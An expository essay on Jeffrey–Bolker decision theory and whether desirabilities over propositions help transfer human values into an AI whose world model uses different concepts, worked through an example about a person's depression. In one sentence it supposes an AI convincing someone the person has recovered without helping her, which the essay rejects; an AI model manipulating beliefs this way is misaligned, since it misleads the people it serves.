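# Whether desirabilities over an agent's own concepts help transfer human values into AI world models

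## Values, concepts and world models

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and values relate to each other and to its choices, where an agent is anything that can deliberate and act. In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a version that assigns values to propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "my sister gets the job", without requiring anyone to value a complete description of the world. An AI may describe the world in concepts quite unlike human ones, in which case it could not directly use values stated in human concepts. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people want, hope that Jeffrey and Bolker's version makes human values easier to transfer to an AI. Others reply that the hard part is to say what the human concepts correspond to in the AI's own description of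 the world, and that a different theory of value only changes where this work has to be done.

### Expected utility

The orthodox rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number representing how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

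The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has the example of a stroll in uncertain weather. With an umbrella the stroll is comfortable, rain or no rain. Without one it is very comfortable if the day stays dry, and miserable if it does not. Suppose the walker's utilities are these:

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Stroll without umbrella | 1 | 0 |
| Stroll with umbrella | 0.6 | 0.6 |

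If the chance of rain is 30 percent, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.6, so the walker should leave it at home. At a 50 percent chance of rain, the expected utility of going without it drops to 0.5, so the walker should take it. The two options tie at 40 percent.

In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure figures like this 0.6, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. The walker chooses between a comfortable stroll for certain and a gamble between the best stroll and the worst. If the walker is indifferent when the gamble gives a 60 percent chance of the best, the comfortable stroll lies six tenths of the way up the scale. The ends of the scale are arbitrary. If it ran from 1 to 5 instead of from 0 to 1, the comfortable stroll would come out at 3.4 and every choice would stay the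 same. A single utility therefore carries no information by itself. The pattern of numbers across many outcomes describes a person's values, so anyone who wants to pass those values on has to pass on the pattern, along with some way of recognising the outcomes.

The rule also doesn't limit what an agent may want. Someone who loves getting soaked would fill in the table differently and could follow the rule just as well.

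### World models and what they contain

The walker's table distinguishes rain from no rain because the walker already thinks in those terms. The terms come from the walker's world model, the internal representation of the world that an agent uses to predict and plan. A world model's ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables it uses to describe the world.

Two models can represent the same events in different ontologies. A television forecaster speaks of a cold front arriving on Tuesday. The computer simulation behind the forecast calculates pressure, temperature, humidity and wind at many points, and it can predict Tuesday's weather correctly without any variable for "cold front". A human forecaster draws the front on the map afterwards. This difference hardly matters for weather, because no one cares about cold fronts for their own sake, but people do care about things that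 relate to the physical details roughly as the front relates to the pressure readings.

Most of these things are latent variables, which are quantities in a world model that the agent infers rather than directly observes. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, points out that much of an ordinary human world model is latent. Our eyes take in light, from which we infer the tree, the car and the other person's happiness. These inferences can be wrong, as when an apparent smile turns out to be a grimace. Statisticians use the term similarly. Imai (2021), in *Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, describes latent variables as unobserved variables that often represent psychological or social constructs, such as depression, intelligence and well-being.

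Minds and statistical models may contain latent variables, which are never measured directly, partly because they make a model simpler. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski (2021) compares two ways to represent five quantities that all rise and fall together. Linking every quantity to every other takes ten links, while adding a sixth, hidden quantity and linking each of the five to it takes only five. If the second model fits the data about as well, it is shorter to write down and often faster to run. Demski suggests that brains evolved latent variables for similar reasons.

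Anyone who adopts the second model for convenience also takes on the belief that there is a further fact beyond the five quantities, which could in principle have been different while they stayed the same. That belief may be false even though the model predicts well, and people can come to value the hidden quantity itself.

Depression is an example of the difficulty. People usually speak of it as one condition that causes a person's symptoms. Fried (2015), in *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*, objects to the common research practice of adding symptoms up into a single score, because it assumes that depression is one discrete condition with interchangeable symptoms. Fried and Nesse counted 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 depressed patients, according to the British Psychological Society's *Depression*. The concept's boundary is also partly conventional.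 Fried (2022), in *Studying Mental Health Problems as Systems, Not Syndromes*, recounts that Cassidy's early criteria required at least six symptoms out of ten, and that when asked why in 1980, Cassidy replied that "it sounded about right". On the rival view, depression is a set of problems that keep one another going, with no single hidden cause. A careful model of a depressed person might therefore not represent depression as a separate thing, though the suffering is still real and the wish to end it still sensible.

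### Value learning

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, statements or other data. Researchers pursue it because nobody can write out human values in full and install them in an AI. Most of this work infers values from behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx argues that this approach is limited because people care about much more than they can ever show by acting, so an AI would have to predict the rest from a small sample.

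Demski separates the difficulty of finding out what a person values from a second one, which would remain even if the first were completely solved. A perfect record of a person's values would be in that person's ontology, and an AI with a different ontology would not automatically know how to use it. Wentworth's pointers problem belongs to this second difficulty. It is the problem of saying what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables a person's values depend on.

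### Two places to put value

The stroll example assigned utilities to outcomes and derived the value of each option from them. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, still the best known in economics, an outcome must be specific in every respect that matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a choice between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. "I drink lemonade" is not specific enough, because lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome must include the weather. If it also matters whether a friend who loves lemonade is there to share it, the outcome must include that too. For someone who cares about many things, outcomes start to look like complete worlds.

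One can assign utilities to complete worlds. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against a strict form of this view, called "reductive utility", but admits that few people may have defended it explicitly. On this view, a world is a full physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function is a computable function that assigns a number to each configuration. Anything less than a complete world, such as the prospect of rain, gets its value as an average over the worlds in which it is true.

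On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and a person values beauty, the utility function has to include a beauty detector, a procedure that starts from the quarks and computes where the beauty is. A person who values someone's recovery from an illness would likewise need a recovery detector.

The alternative is Jeffrey's theory, which treats propositions as the objects of both belief and desire. An agent can judge both how likely rain is and how welcome it would be. Acts are propositions that the agent can make true. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a compact recent statement of the set-up, which consists of the possibilities the agent entertains, a subset of these that count as available acts, and a probability and a value for each possibility. They chose it to study agents who are still working out what they value, since such an agent can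 begin with coarse possibilities and divide them more finely later.

An agent's proposition algebra is the set of propositions it can entertain. If the algebra contains A and B, it also contains "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". The desirability of A, written U(A), is the value the agent assigns to A being true. It is the average value of the different ways A could be true, weighted by the agent's probabilities. For the walker who expects rain with 30 percent probability, the desirability of "I go for a stroll without my umbrella" is 0.7, the same figure as before.

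The figures agree because an agent who has a utility for every world and a probability for every proposition can always calculate desirabilities by averaging. The approaches differ in what they assume at the start. Jeffrey and Bolker begin with propositions and require only that their values cohere with one another, so the agent never needs a complete world to average over, and the theory need not include any. Demski points out that this gives tables and chairs the same standing as quarks, because an agent infers all of them from experience and can have beliefs and preferences about any of them.

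### Ana's recovery

Demski illustrates the mismatch between ontologies with an AI that tries to rid people of depression.

Suppose a person wants Ana to recover from depression. In the person's world model, depression is a single thing that Ana has and could be free of, and it explains why she sleeps badly, has no energy and is low most of the day. The person cannot picture it any other way, because the full detail is too much to hold in mind. An AI that is available to help has a world model that closely tracks Ana's sleep, mood and energy, and how they affect each other. A bad night leaves her tired, tiredness keeps her from doing things that would lift her mood, and low mood makes her sleep badly the next night. The AI can predict how her coming month will go, and what a change in her routine would do, far better than the person can, but its world model has no variable for depression.

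Real AI systems trained on human text can use the word, but experiments are needed to find out whether the variables they use to predict and plan include anything that matches the human concept. The example assumes that this AI's variables include nothing that matches it.

Demski rejects two options for the AI. It could try to convince the person that Ana has recovered, but that would change the person's beliefs without helping Ana. Or it could plan with the person's cruder model instead of its own, but then it wouldn't use the knowledge that made it worth asking. The person wants the AI to use what it knows about sleep, mood and energy to bring about Ana's recovery, which requires some way to connect the AI's description of Ana to the person's.

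The connection might become difficult when some symptoms improve and others do not. Suppose that after a treatment Ana sleeps well and has her energy back, but her mood stays flat. The AI's model can describe this result hour by hour, but its variables do not include whether she has recovered, and the value of the treatment to the person depends on that. The person may have a firm answer, may hesitate, or may never have considered that some symptoms could improve without the others.

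Suppose value learning has worked perfectly, so that the AI knows a person's values without error, and the AI is built to serve them. Would the AI find it easier to act on those values if they were written as desirabilities over the person's own propositions, such as "Ana recovers from depression", than as a utility function over complete worlds? To act on them, it has to choose plans that bring about what the person values, but it can describe those plans only in terms of sleep, mood and energy.

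Desirabilities might solve the problem, because they assign value directly to the concept the person cares about, so no one has to rebuild that concept out of physical detail. They might only make the problem easier, by removing the need for a recovery detector that works on whole universes but leaving some smaller task of connecting the person's propositions with the AI's. Or they might just move the problem, if deciding which patterns of sleep, mood and energy count as Ana's recovery is the same work the detector would have had to do.

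## Desirability in the theory of Jeffrey and Bolker

Whether desirabilities would help the AI trying to help Ana depends on what a set of them contains and what it takes for granted. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory starts from an agent's preferences between propositions. If those preferences meet four conditions, the theory derives from them a numerical probability and desirability for every proposition the agent ranks.

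In this theory, preferring A to B means that an agent would rather learn that A is true than that B is true. The philosopher James Joyce explains this reading in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*. A desirability therefore measures how welcome a piece of news would be. The person who cares about Ana would be glad to hear that she recovers and sorry to hear that she does not, whether or not they can affect the outcome.

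### The propositions an agent ranks

The agent's propositions form a Boolean algebra. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, pictures a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "A or B" is then the union of the two sets, "A and B" is their overlap, and "not A" is everything outside A.

Every such algebra contains a tautology, T, such as "Ana recovers or she does not", which is true in all the worlds. It also contains an impossible proposition, such as "Ana recovers and she does not", which is true in none. The agent ranks T but not the impossible proposition, since nobody could learn that the impossible proposition is true. Bolker treats any proposition the agent gives zero probability the same way and leaves it out of the algebra.

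His theorem also requires the algebra to be complete and atomless. A complete algebra contains the disjunction of any collection of its propositions, even an infinite collection. If it contains "Ana recovers in week 1", "Ana recovers in week 2" and so on for every week, it also contains "Ana recovers in some week". In an atomless algebra, every proposition except the impossible one can be split into more specific ones. In Broome's example, "I have a refreshing swim with friends" splits according to whether the swimmer gets cramp, "I swim and get cramp" splits according to whether the swimmer drowns, and so on without end.

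### Four conditions on preference

London and Mohseni set out the four conditions compactly. The first, ordering, requires that the agent can compare any two propositions and that the comparisons are transitive. If the person prefers Ana's recovery to her getting a pay rise, and the pay rise to her winning a raffle, they must prefer the recovery to the raffle win. Requiring every pair to be comparable is a strong demand, because someone who cannot say whether they would rather hear that Ana recovers or that her brother finds work fails to meet it.

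The second condition is the averaging axiom. If A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank below A and above B. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" must rank equal to both. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum post on the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, gives the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum. This person should rank the news "you will visit one or the other" below a certain visit to the first museum and above a certain visit to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the axiom by arguing that no proposition should be better, or worse, than every way it could be true.

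The axiom covers only incompatible propositions because, when two propositions are compatible, "one or the other or both" can be more desirable than either. Suppose that either of two medicines would help Ana but that taking both would undo the benefit. Let taking only the first, only the second and both be equally probable, with desirabilities of 10, 10 and 0. "Ana takes the first medicine" then has a desirability of 5, the average of 10 and 0, and so does "Ana takes the second medicine". "Ana takes at least one" has a desirability of about 6.7, the average of all three.

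The third condition, impartiality, is harder to understand. Suppose there are four possibilities: Ana moves to Leeds, she moves to York, she stays at home and recovers, or she stays at home and does not recover. A person is indifferent between the two moves but would rather hear that she stays and recovers. This person is then asked to compare two pieces of news, "Leeds, or home and recovered" and "York, or home and recovered". If the person thought York the more probable move, they would prefer the first piece of news, because it would give a higher chance that Ana stays and recovers. If they are indifferent between the two pieces of news, they must think the two moves equally probable.

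This gives a test for equal probability that uses only preferences. Impartiality requires the test to have the same result whichever third proposition the agent uses, as long as that proposition excludes both moves and is not ranked equal to them. If the person is indifferent in the comparison above, they must also be indifferent between "Leeds, or home and not recovered" and "York, or home and not recovered".

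Broome finds the axiom unsatisfactory because the explanation of why the test works assumes that agents average by probability, which the axioms are supposed to establish. He adds that a postulate in Savage's theory has the same defect. Jeffrey was also frank about the axiom, remarking, "The axiom is there because we need it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The last condition, continuity, excludes sudden jumps. In the sequence "Ana recovers within one week", "Ana recovers within two weeks" and so on, each proposition implies the next, and Ana recovers eventually exactly when at least one of them is true. If the person strictly prefers an eventual recovery to a pay rise for Ana, then from some week onwards the person must also prefer "Ana recovers within that many weeks" to the pay rise. The same holds in reverse for anything the person ranks strictly above an eventual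 recovery. London and Mohseni print the condition with "at least as good as" instead of strict preference, which is too strong because it would force recovery within some finite number of weeks to be exactly as good as eventual recovery.

### Bolker's theorem

Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, proved the mathematical result on which the theory rests. A year later Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated and interpreted it for Jeffrey's model. If an agent's preferences over a complete, atomless algebra meet all four conditions, then there are a probability P and a second function v such that

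U(A) = v(A) / P(A)

for every proposition A except the impossible one, and the agent prefers A to B exactly when U(A) is greater than U(B). More than one pair of P and v may fit the same preferences.

The function v is a signed measure, so v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B) whenever A and B are incompatible, and unlike a probability, v can be negative. Broome regards v as a convenient construction, the product of desirability U and probability. It measures how much a proposition contributes to the agent's prospects as a whole, so a wonderful but very unlikely possibility has a high U and a small v.

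Let R be "Ana recovers". Suppose the person gives R a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.5, and gives "not R" a desirability of 0. The remaining numbers follow:

| | P | v | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: Ana recovers | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Not R: Ana does not recover | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| T: she recovers or she does not | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The tautology tells the person nothing new, so its desirability of 5 is how desirable the person finds Ana's current prospects. Anything above 5 is good news and anything below 5 is bad news. The zero point is arbitrary, as it was on the walker's scale. Setting the tautology at 0, as Broome does, would move R to 5, "not R" to −5, and v(not R) to −2.5.

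An agent whose preferences meet the theorem's conditions ranks propositions as if it were using these numbers, even if it never does this arithmetic.

### Any partition gives the same answer

The averaging formula follows from the theorem in one step. When A and B are incompatible, both v and P add up, so

U(A or B) = [v(A) + v(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)] = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For R and "not R" this gives (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) / 1 = 5, the figure in the table. The formula gives the exact desirability of the disjunction, which the averaging axiom only required to lie between the desirabilities of its parts.

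The weights are the probabilities that the agent already gives to A and B. Ramsey's method for the stroll used a gamble in which someone sets the chance of the best outcome at 60 percent. Broome stresses that Jeffrey's theory needs no such gamble. To consider "Ana recovers or she does not", the agent doesn't have to imagine a device that decides at random whether she recovers.

The formula extends to any number of parts. A partition is a set of propositions that exclude each other and together cover every possibility. Let S₁, S₂, … Sₙ be a partition. A is true in exactly one of the ways "A and S₁", "A and S₂" and so on, so v(A) is the sum of v over these ways. Each term equals U(A and Sᵢ) × P(A and Sᵢ). Dividing the sum by P(A) gives

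U(A) = U(A and S₁) P(S₁ | A) + … + U(A and Sₙ) P(Sₙ | A),

where P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of Sᵢ given that A is true. The left side does not mention the partition, so every partition must give the same U(A). This property is partition invariance.

To see it at work, let M be "Ana takes a new medicine", and suppose the person cares about the medicine only for its bearing on her recovery. The person's probabilities are these:

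| | Ana recovers | Ana does not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes the medicine | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Ana does not take it | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Her probability of recovery is 0.8 if she takes the medicine and 0.4 if she does not, so U(M) = 8 and U(not M) = 4. Averaging over the medicine gives the tautology a desirability of 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. Averaging over recovery also gave 5, as does averaging over all four cells of the table.

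The person can therefore think through Ana's prospects under whichever headings are convenient, and no list of headings is basic. But the proof uses one P and one v throughout, so it covers only partitions within a single agent's algebra. The AI's distinctions of sleep, mood and energy would give the right desirability for R if the person's own probabilities and values extended to them, but partition invariance doesn't supply that extension.

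### What impartiality adds to averaging

The averaging axiom is easy to accept, while impartiality seems to be there for technical reasons. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, written for a 1998 symposium in Jeffrey's honour, explains what the theory would lose without impartiality.

Bolker's explanation uses a function that he named after Jeffrey. Pick any number x as a yardstick and compute

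J(x, A) = x · P(A) − v(A).

This equals P(A)(x − U(A)), so it is zero exactly when x equals U(A), the desirability of A. For R it is 0.5x − 5, which is zero at x = 10. For "not R" it is 0.5x, which is zero at x = 0. Their sum is x − 5, which is zero at x = 5, the desirability of the tautology.

J is additive over incompatible propositions when x is fixed, and it rises with x and crosses zero once when A is fixed. Bolker proved that every preference ranking that satisfies averaging and some continuity assumptions comes from a function with these two properties. But without impartiality, that function need not have the form x · P(A) − v(A), and there may be no single probability behind the ranking. Bolker calls such rankings "too general" for decision theory.

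A variation on Ana's possible moves shows what can go wrong. Give each move a desirability of 5, "home and recovered" 10 and "home and not recovered" 0. Suppose the person gives all four possibilities equal weight, with one exception: York counts three times as much as the others whenever the average falls below 5. The combined news then has these desirabilities:

| | Or home and recovered | Or home and not recovered |
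|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| York | 7.5 | 3.75 |

The person's ranking satisfies averaging, because every figure lies between the figures for its parts. But York is as probable as Leeds according to the first column and three times as probable according to the second. No single set of probabilities could produce this ranking, so it violates impartiality.

Bolker describes the difference geometrically. When J has the form x · P(A) − v(A), changing x only changes the proportions in which two fixed measures, P and v, combine, so all the resulting measures lie in a two-dimensional space. In the York example they do not, because a third measure is needed to represent York's extra weight. Bolker proved that a ranking is impartial if and only if the space its measures span is two-dimensional.

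In the slides for his symposium talk, Bolker (1998) likened impartiality in *The Logic of Decision* to the parallel postulate in geometry and described it as a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". He also asked whether a worthwhile decision theory could do with less, perhaps with a three-dimensional space. In such a theory, an agent would still have a ranking in which disjunctions fall between their parts, but the ranking would not separate into one set of beliefs and one set of values. Computing a desirability as a probability-weighted average requires both the impartiality and averaging conditions.

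### Learning that something is true

The four conditions apply to an agent's preferences at a single time. To say how desirabilities change when the agent learns something takes further assumptions. Suppose the agent becomes certain of a proposition E, that the possibilities within E keep their relative probabilities, and that the agent's basic wants stay the same. The new probability of A is then P(A and E) / P(E), and the new v of A is v(A and E) / P(E). Dividing the second by the first cancels P(E), so

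new U(A) = v(A and E) / P(A and E) = U(A and E).

After the person learns E, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E". When the person learns that Ana is taking the medicine, the tautology's desirability rises from 5 to U(M), which is 8. The desirability of recovery stays at 10, because the person cares about the medicine only as a means to recovery, but the probability of recovery rises to 0.8.

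The medicine's desirability stays at 8, since "M and M" is just M, and now equals that of the tautology. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) reports that critics found such results absurd, because becoming certain of one's favourite option seems to turn a preference for it into indifference. Jeffrey replied that the right comparison is between the tautology's desirability before and after the news. The person's view of Ana's prospects has risen from 5 to 8, and this rise measures how welcome the news was.

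Joyce accepts the reply but thinks it is incomplete. A person who is sure that Ana is taking this medicine gives zero probability to every alternative that excludes it. Those alternatives then have no separate desirabilities, so the person can't say which would have been second best. Joyce's solution uses a kind of conditional probability that remains defined for propositions with zero probability.

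The rule also depends on the agent learning nothing beyond E. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* gives two conditions under which new probabilities should be the old ones conditional on E: the agent must now fully believe E, and E's relevance to every other proposition must be unchanged. Suppose the person hears about the medicine from a doctor who mentions that it seldom works. The chance of recovery given the medicine drops below 0.8, and the old U(M) no longer describes Ana's prospects. The rule gives the right answer only if E includes the doctor's remark as well as M.

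Wants can change too. Someone who learns that Ana has recovered might come to care less about her health and more about her career. The philosopher Richard Bradley argues in *Conditional desirability* that an attitude conditional on E is part of the agent's present state of mind, not a forecast of the attitude the agent would have after learning E. U(A and E) is likewise a present value, and it becomes the value of A after learning E only if the agent's wants do not change.

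### Atomlessness as an assumption

Broome points out that an atomless algebra cannot contain a proposition that is true in only one world, since such a proposition could not be divided into more specific ones. So however specific a proposition is, its desirability is an average over more specific ones. "Ana recovers and stays well for ten years" leaves open where she lives and whom she meets, and its desirability depends on how probable the person thinks the better and worse versions are.

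The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy justifies the assumption with a coin-toss argument. Any way a proposition could be true splits into two cases, one where some coin would land heads if tossed and one where it would land tails, and further tosses split each case again. This shows that finer propositions are always available, but not that any agent has considered them. A person or a computer with a finite memory can store only finitely many.

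Atomlessness is therefore a structural assumption needed to prove the theorem, not a finding about minds. Joyce counts it among the axioms that an agent could violate and still have probabilities and desirabilities. He defends it as a requirement that the agent's rankings could be coherently extended to a richer algebra. London and Mohseni similarly give their limited agents a coarse algebra within a complete, atomless one.

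The three-line table for Ana's recovery shows what the assumption contributes. Suppose the person could entertain only R, the tautology and "not R", and preferred them in that order. This ranking satisfies averaging, but it fits every probability of recovery between 0 and 1, because each would place the tautology's desirability somewhere between 0 and 10. The figure of 0.5 was an extra supposition that could not be derived from the ranking.

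More propositions allow more comparisons. Coin tosses can split R into equally probable pieces as small as one likes, and an agent who ranks disjunctions of these pieces reveals much more about its probabilities than one who ranks only three propositions. Real agents lie somewhere between these two extremes. The averaging formula works for a finite algebra once P and v are given, but Bolker's theorem does not guarantee that we can derive them from a finite agent's preferences.

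## What happens to desirabilities when propositions are split

An agent with finite memory has to stop dividing its propositions somewhere. Someone who gives Ana's recovery a desirability of 10 may never have considered how long the recovery would last, although that could matter a great deal. Refinement splits a proposition into finer ones that exclude each other and together exhaust it. Coarsening merges finer propositions into one. The averaging formula completely determines the desirability of the merged proposition, but it leaves the desirabilities of the finer propositions almost entirely open when a proposition is split.

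### Merging and splitting

Suppose Ana's recovery, R, could be lasting or brief. In a lasting recovery, L, she stays well, and in a brief one, B, she relapses within a year. If L has a desirability of 20, B has a desirability of 0 and they are equally probable, the averaging formula gives R a desirability of 10.

The calculation does not work in reverse. Someone who knows only that R is worth 10 and that L and B are equally probable has one equation, 0.5 U(L) + 0.5 U(B) = 10, for two unknown desirabilities. Whatever number they try for U(L), there is a U(B) that fits, namely 20 − U(L). Here are three of the solutions, with the desirability R would have if the odds of a lasting recovery improved:

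| The person's view | U(L) | U(B) | U(R) if 50% of recoveries last | U(R) if 80% last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration makes no difference | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A brief recovery is no better than none | 20 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| A relapse is worse than never recovering | 40 | −20 | 10 | 28 |

People with these three views all value R at 10 as long as nothing changes the odds of a relapse. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, points out that a disjunction becomes more desirable when the agent learns that its better part is the more likely one. If all three people read that 80 percent of recoveries last, their values for R will differ by as much as 18 points.

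So "recovery is worth 10" depends partly on what someone wants and partly on how likely they think a relapse is. Using finer propositions does not remove this dependence on beliefs, because L also divides into better and worse versions.

### Counting the free quantities

If R splits into n parts whose conditional probabilities are known, there are n unknown desirabilities and one equation, so n − 1 of the desirabilities are free. Usually the conditional probabilities are unknown as well. They must add up to 1, so n − 1 of them are also free, which makes 2n − 2 free values in total.

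Bolker's two functions give the same count. Each of the n parts has a value of v and a probability, which makes 2n unknowns. There are two equations, because the values of v must add up to v(R) and the probabilities must add up to P(R).

Splitting recovery into lasting (L) and brief (B) leaves two quantities free, such as the share of recoveries that last and the desirability of a lasting one. If a quarter of recoveries last and a lasting one is worth 28, the lasting recoveries contribute 7 to the average of 10. The brief ones must then contribute 3, and since they make up three quarters of the cases, each is worth 4. A split into ten parts leaves 18 quantities free.

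The number of free quantities grows with each proposition that the new distinction splits. The earlier table for Ana's medicine had separate cells for recovering with the medicine and recovering without it. Splitting both cells by whether the recovery lasts leaves four quantities free, because the medicine might affect both the chance of a relapse and how good a lasting recovery would be.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. If no kind of recovery could be worse than 0, then a kind that makes up half of all recoveries is worth at most 20, and a kind that makes up a tenth is worth at most 100. But the averaging axiom doesn't imply this lower bound, and someone who dreads a relapse would reject the bound.

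### Distinctions the agent has never made

These free quantities may already exist in the person's mind. An agent that meets the conditions of Bolker's theorem ranks L and B, so it has a definite U(L). To learn it, we can ask more questions, such as whether the agent would rather hear that Ana has recovered for good or that she got a pay rise.

A person who has never thought about relapses has no U(L). It is also unclear what their 10 was an average of. Perhaps they pictured Ana getting well and staying well. Once someone mentions relapses, the person may decide that R was worth only 6 all along.

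Many cases lie in between. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) distinguishes four layers of possibilities. The innermost layer contains the possibilities an agent is attending to. The second contains those the agent has a view about but isn't attending to, such as whether there is milk in the fridge. The third contains those the agent could easily consider but has formed no view about, such as whether most people in Kathmandu keep milk in their fridges. The outermost contains those the agent cannot conceive of. For example, the ancient Egyptians could not have formed an opinion about which smartphone has the best battery.

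Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use a more practical test. An agent is aware of a possibility if it could take the possibility into account in the decision at hand without gathering evidence or reflecting further. By this test, someone who knows that people relapse, but forgot it when valuing R, was unaware of it at the time. Like someone who never knew, they need some way to get from their old attitudes to new ones.

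### Beliefs when awareness grows

Most work on growing awareness concerns probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson describe a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a flat and has considered only whether the rent will go up. The tenant then realises that the landlord might sell. This is expansion, because the new possibility is incompatible with everything the tenant had considered. Later the tenant hears that interest rates might rise, which is refinement because it splits the existing possibilities.

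Bradley's *Decision theory with a human face* (2017) defends a conservative rule for both kinds of change, which the economists Karni and Vierø had earlier named Reverse Bayesianism. The rule preserves the ratios between the agent's old probabilities. In Bradley's later example, a race seems to have two horses, Speedy and Steady, until a third enters. If Speedy had a 60 percent chance and Steady 40 percent, and the third horse gets 10 percent, the rule gives Speedy 54 percent and Steady 36 percent, which keeps the odds between them at three to two.

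In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so the rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the person gave R a probability of 0.5 before thinking of relapses, R still has a probability of 0.5 afterwards. The rule does not determine how to divide the 0.5 between L and B, or how desirable each of them is.

Even this modest rule has counterexamples. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone going to a cinema that shows only French and German films and wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy. The person, whose French and German are poor, then realizes that the difficulty of the language will matter too. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language will probably be simple, and the person associates simple language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely than before, even though the person has only noticed a new distinction.

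Bradley replies that the growth in awareness and the inference from it are two steps, and that the rule applies only to the first. Steele and Stefánsson had already considered a similar reply and rejected it as artificial, because nothing prompts a separate second step.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani raised a more serious difficulty. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. The odds between heads and tails should stay even. According to the rule, the odds between heads and the lion should stay even too, but both can stay even only if you give Stonehenge a probability of zero.

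Bradley accepts the objection. His solution, adapted from work by Joe Roussos, is that the agent must first choose which new proposition corresponds to each old one. In the coin case, the old proposition "tails" corresponds to "lion or Stonehenge", not to "lion" alone. Bradley adds that the theory still needs an account of what makes one correspondence better than another. So a single agent can face a problem of matching concepts when its own concepts change.

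### Expecting to become more aware

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines how an agent's probabilities must change when its awareness grows, but they think there are limits on the changes it can rationally expect. Their principle of Awareness Reflection requires an agent's present probability for a proposition to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have once it is more aware.

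They illustrate it with a trip to the beach. You give sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4, and weather you haven't thought of 0.2. You expect that when you work out what the other weather might be, you are equally likely to end up with 0.6 for sunshine and 0.2 for cloud, or the reverse. The average for each is still 0.4, so you satisfy the principle. But you are certain you will come to think one of them three times as likely as the other, which breaks Bradley's rule.

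The argument for the principle is that an agent has no reason to distrust a later self that is just as rational and informed and differs only in being more aware. Steele and Stefánsson also argue that someone who violates the principle will accept a series of bets that each look fair when offered but together guarantee a loss.

The principle applies only if the agent can list the probabilities it might end up with and is sure that nothing except its awareness will change. Mind-altering drugs would break the second condition, as would an experience that overturned the agent's whole system of beliefs.

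Under a companion principle that concerns values more directly, Preference Awareness Reflection, an agent should not expect greater awareness alone to reverse its ranking of two acts. Someone who prefers the beach now, but expects to prefer staying at home once they are more aware, would pay today to avoid changing their mind. Steele and Stefánsson think such a payment may be irrational.

They also consider the objection that it can be sensible to restrict one's own future choices. A father worn out by toddlers might have a vasectomy because he expects to forget how hard these years were. They answer that the father has more vivid information now than he will later, whereas the beachgoer would be paying to act on less information. This answer limits the principle to cases where the later self knows better.

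### Splitting an act

London and Mohseni extend this reasoning from probabilities to desirabilities. In their model, a binary refinement replaces one of the agent's acts, A, with two variants, A₁ and A₂, which the agent had not previously told apart. Splitting k − 1 times produces k variants, for any finite k.

The agent's set of acts may also include a catch-all, "do something I haven't thought of yet". Discovering a new option then counts as splitting the catch-all, so the model covers expansion as well as refinement. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this works for every agent. To grasp "every other way the world might be", an agent would need some idea of the full range of possibilities, which it lacks. An agent that doesn't suspect it has missed anything has no such proposition. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever the agent thinks it may have overlooked, and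 this is enough for an agent that suspects there are better options.

Before the agent splits A, it does not know what the variants will be. London and Mohseni assume that it still has a probability distribution over the desirabilities, u₁ and u₂, and the probabilities that it will assign to the two variants. They then impose two conditions.

They call the first condition the Refinement Reflection Principle. Let q be the probability that the agent, after thinking, will give to the first variant on the assumption that A is true. The principle requires that

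U₀(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂],

where U₀(A) is the desirability of A before the refinement and E stands for the expected value according to the agent's distribution. In other words, the present value of A must equal the value the agent expects A to have after reflection.

This principle is weaker than the averaging formula, which relates values that an agent holds at the same time. Someone who values an act at 10 may decide after reflection that it is worth 6 or 14, as long as they did not expect their value to move in either direction. But under the principle, a person who knows that they always forget about relapses should already have lowered their value for a treatment to allow for them.

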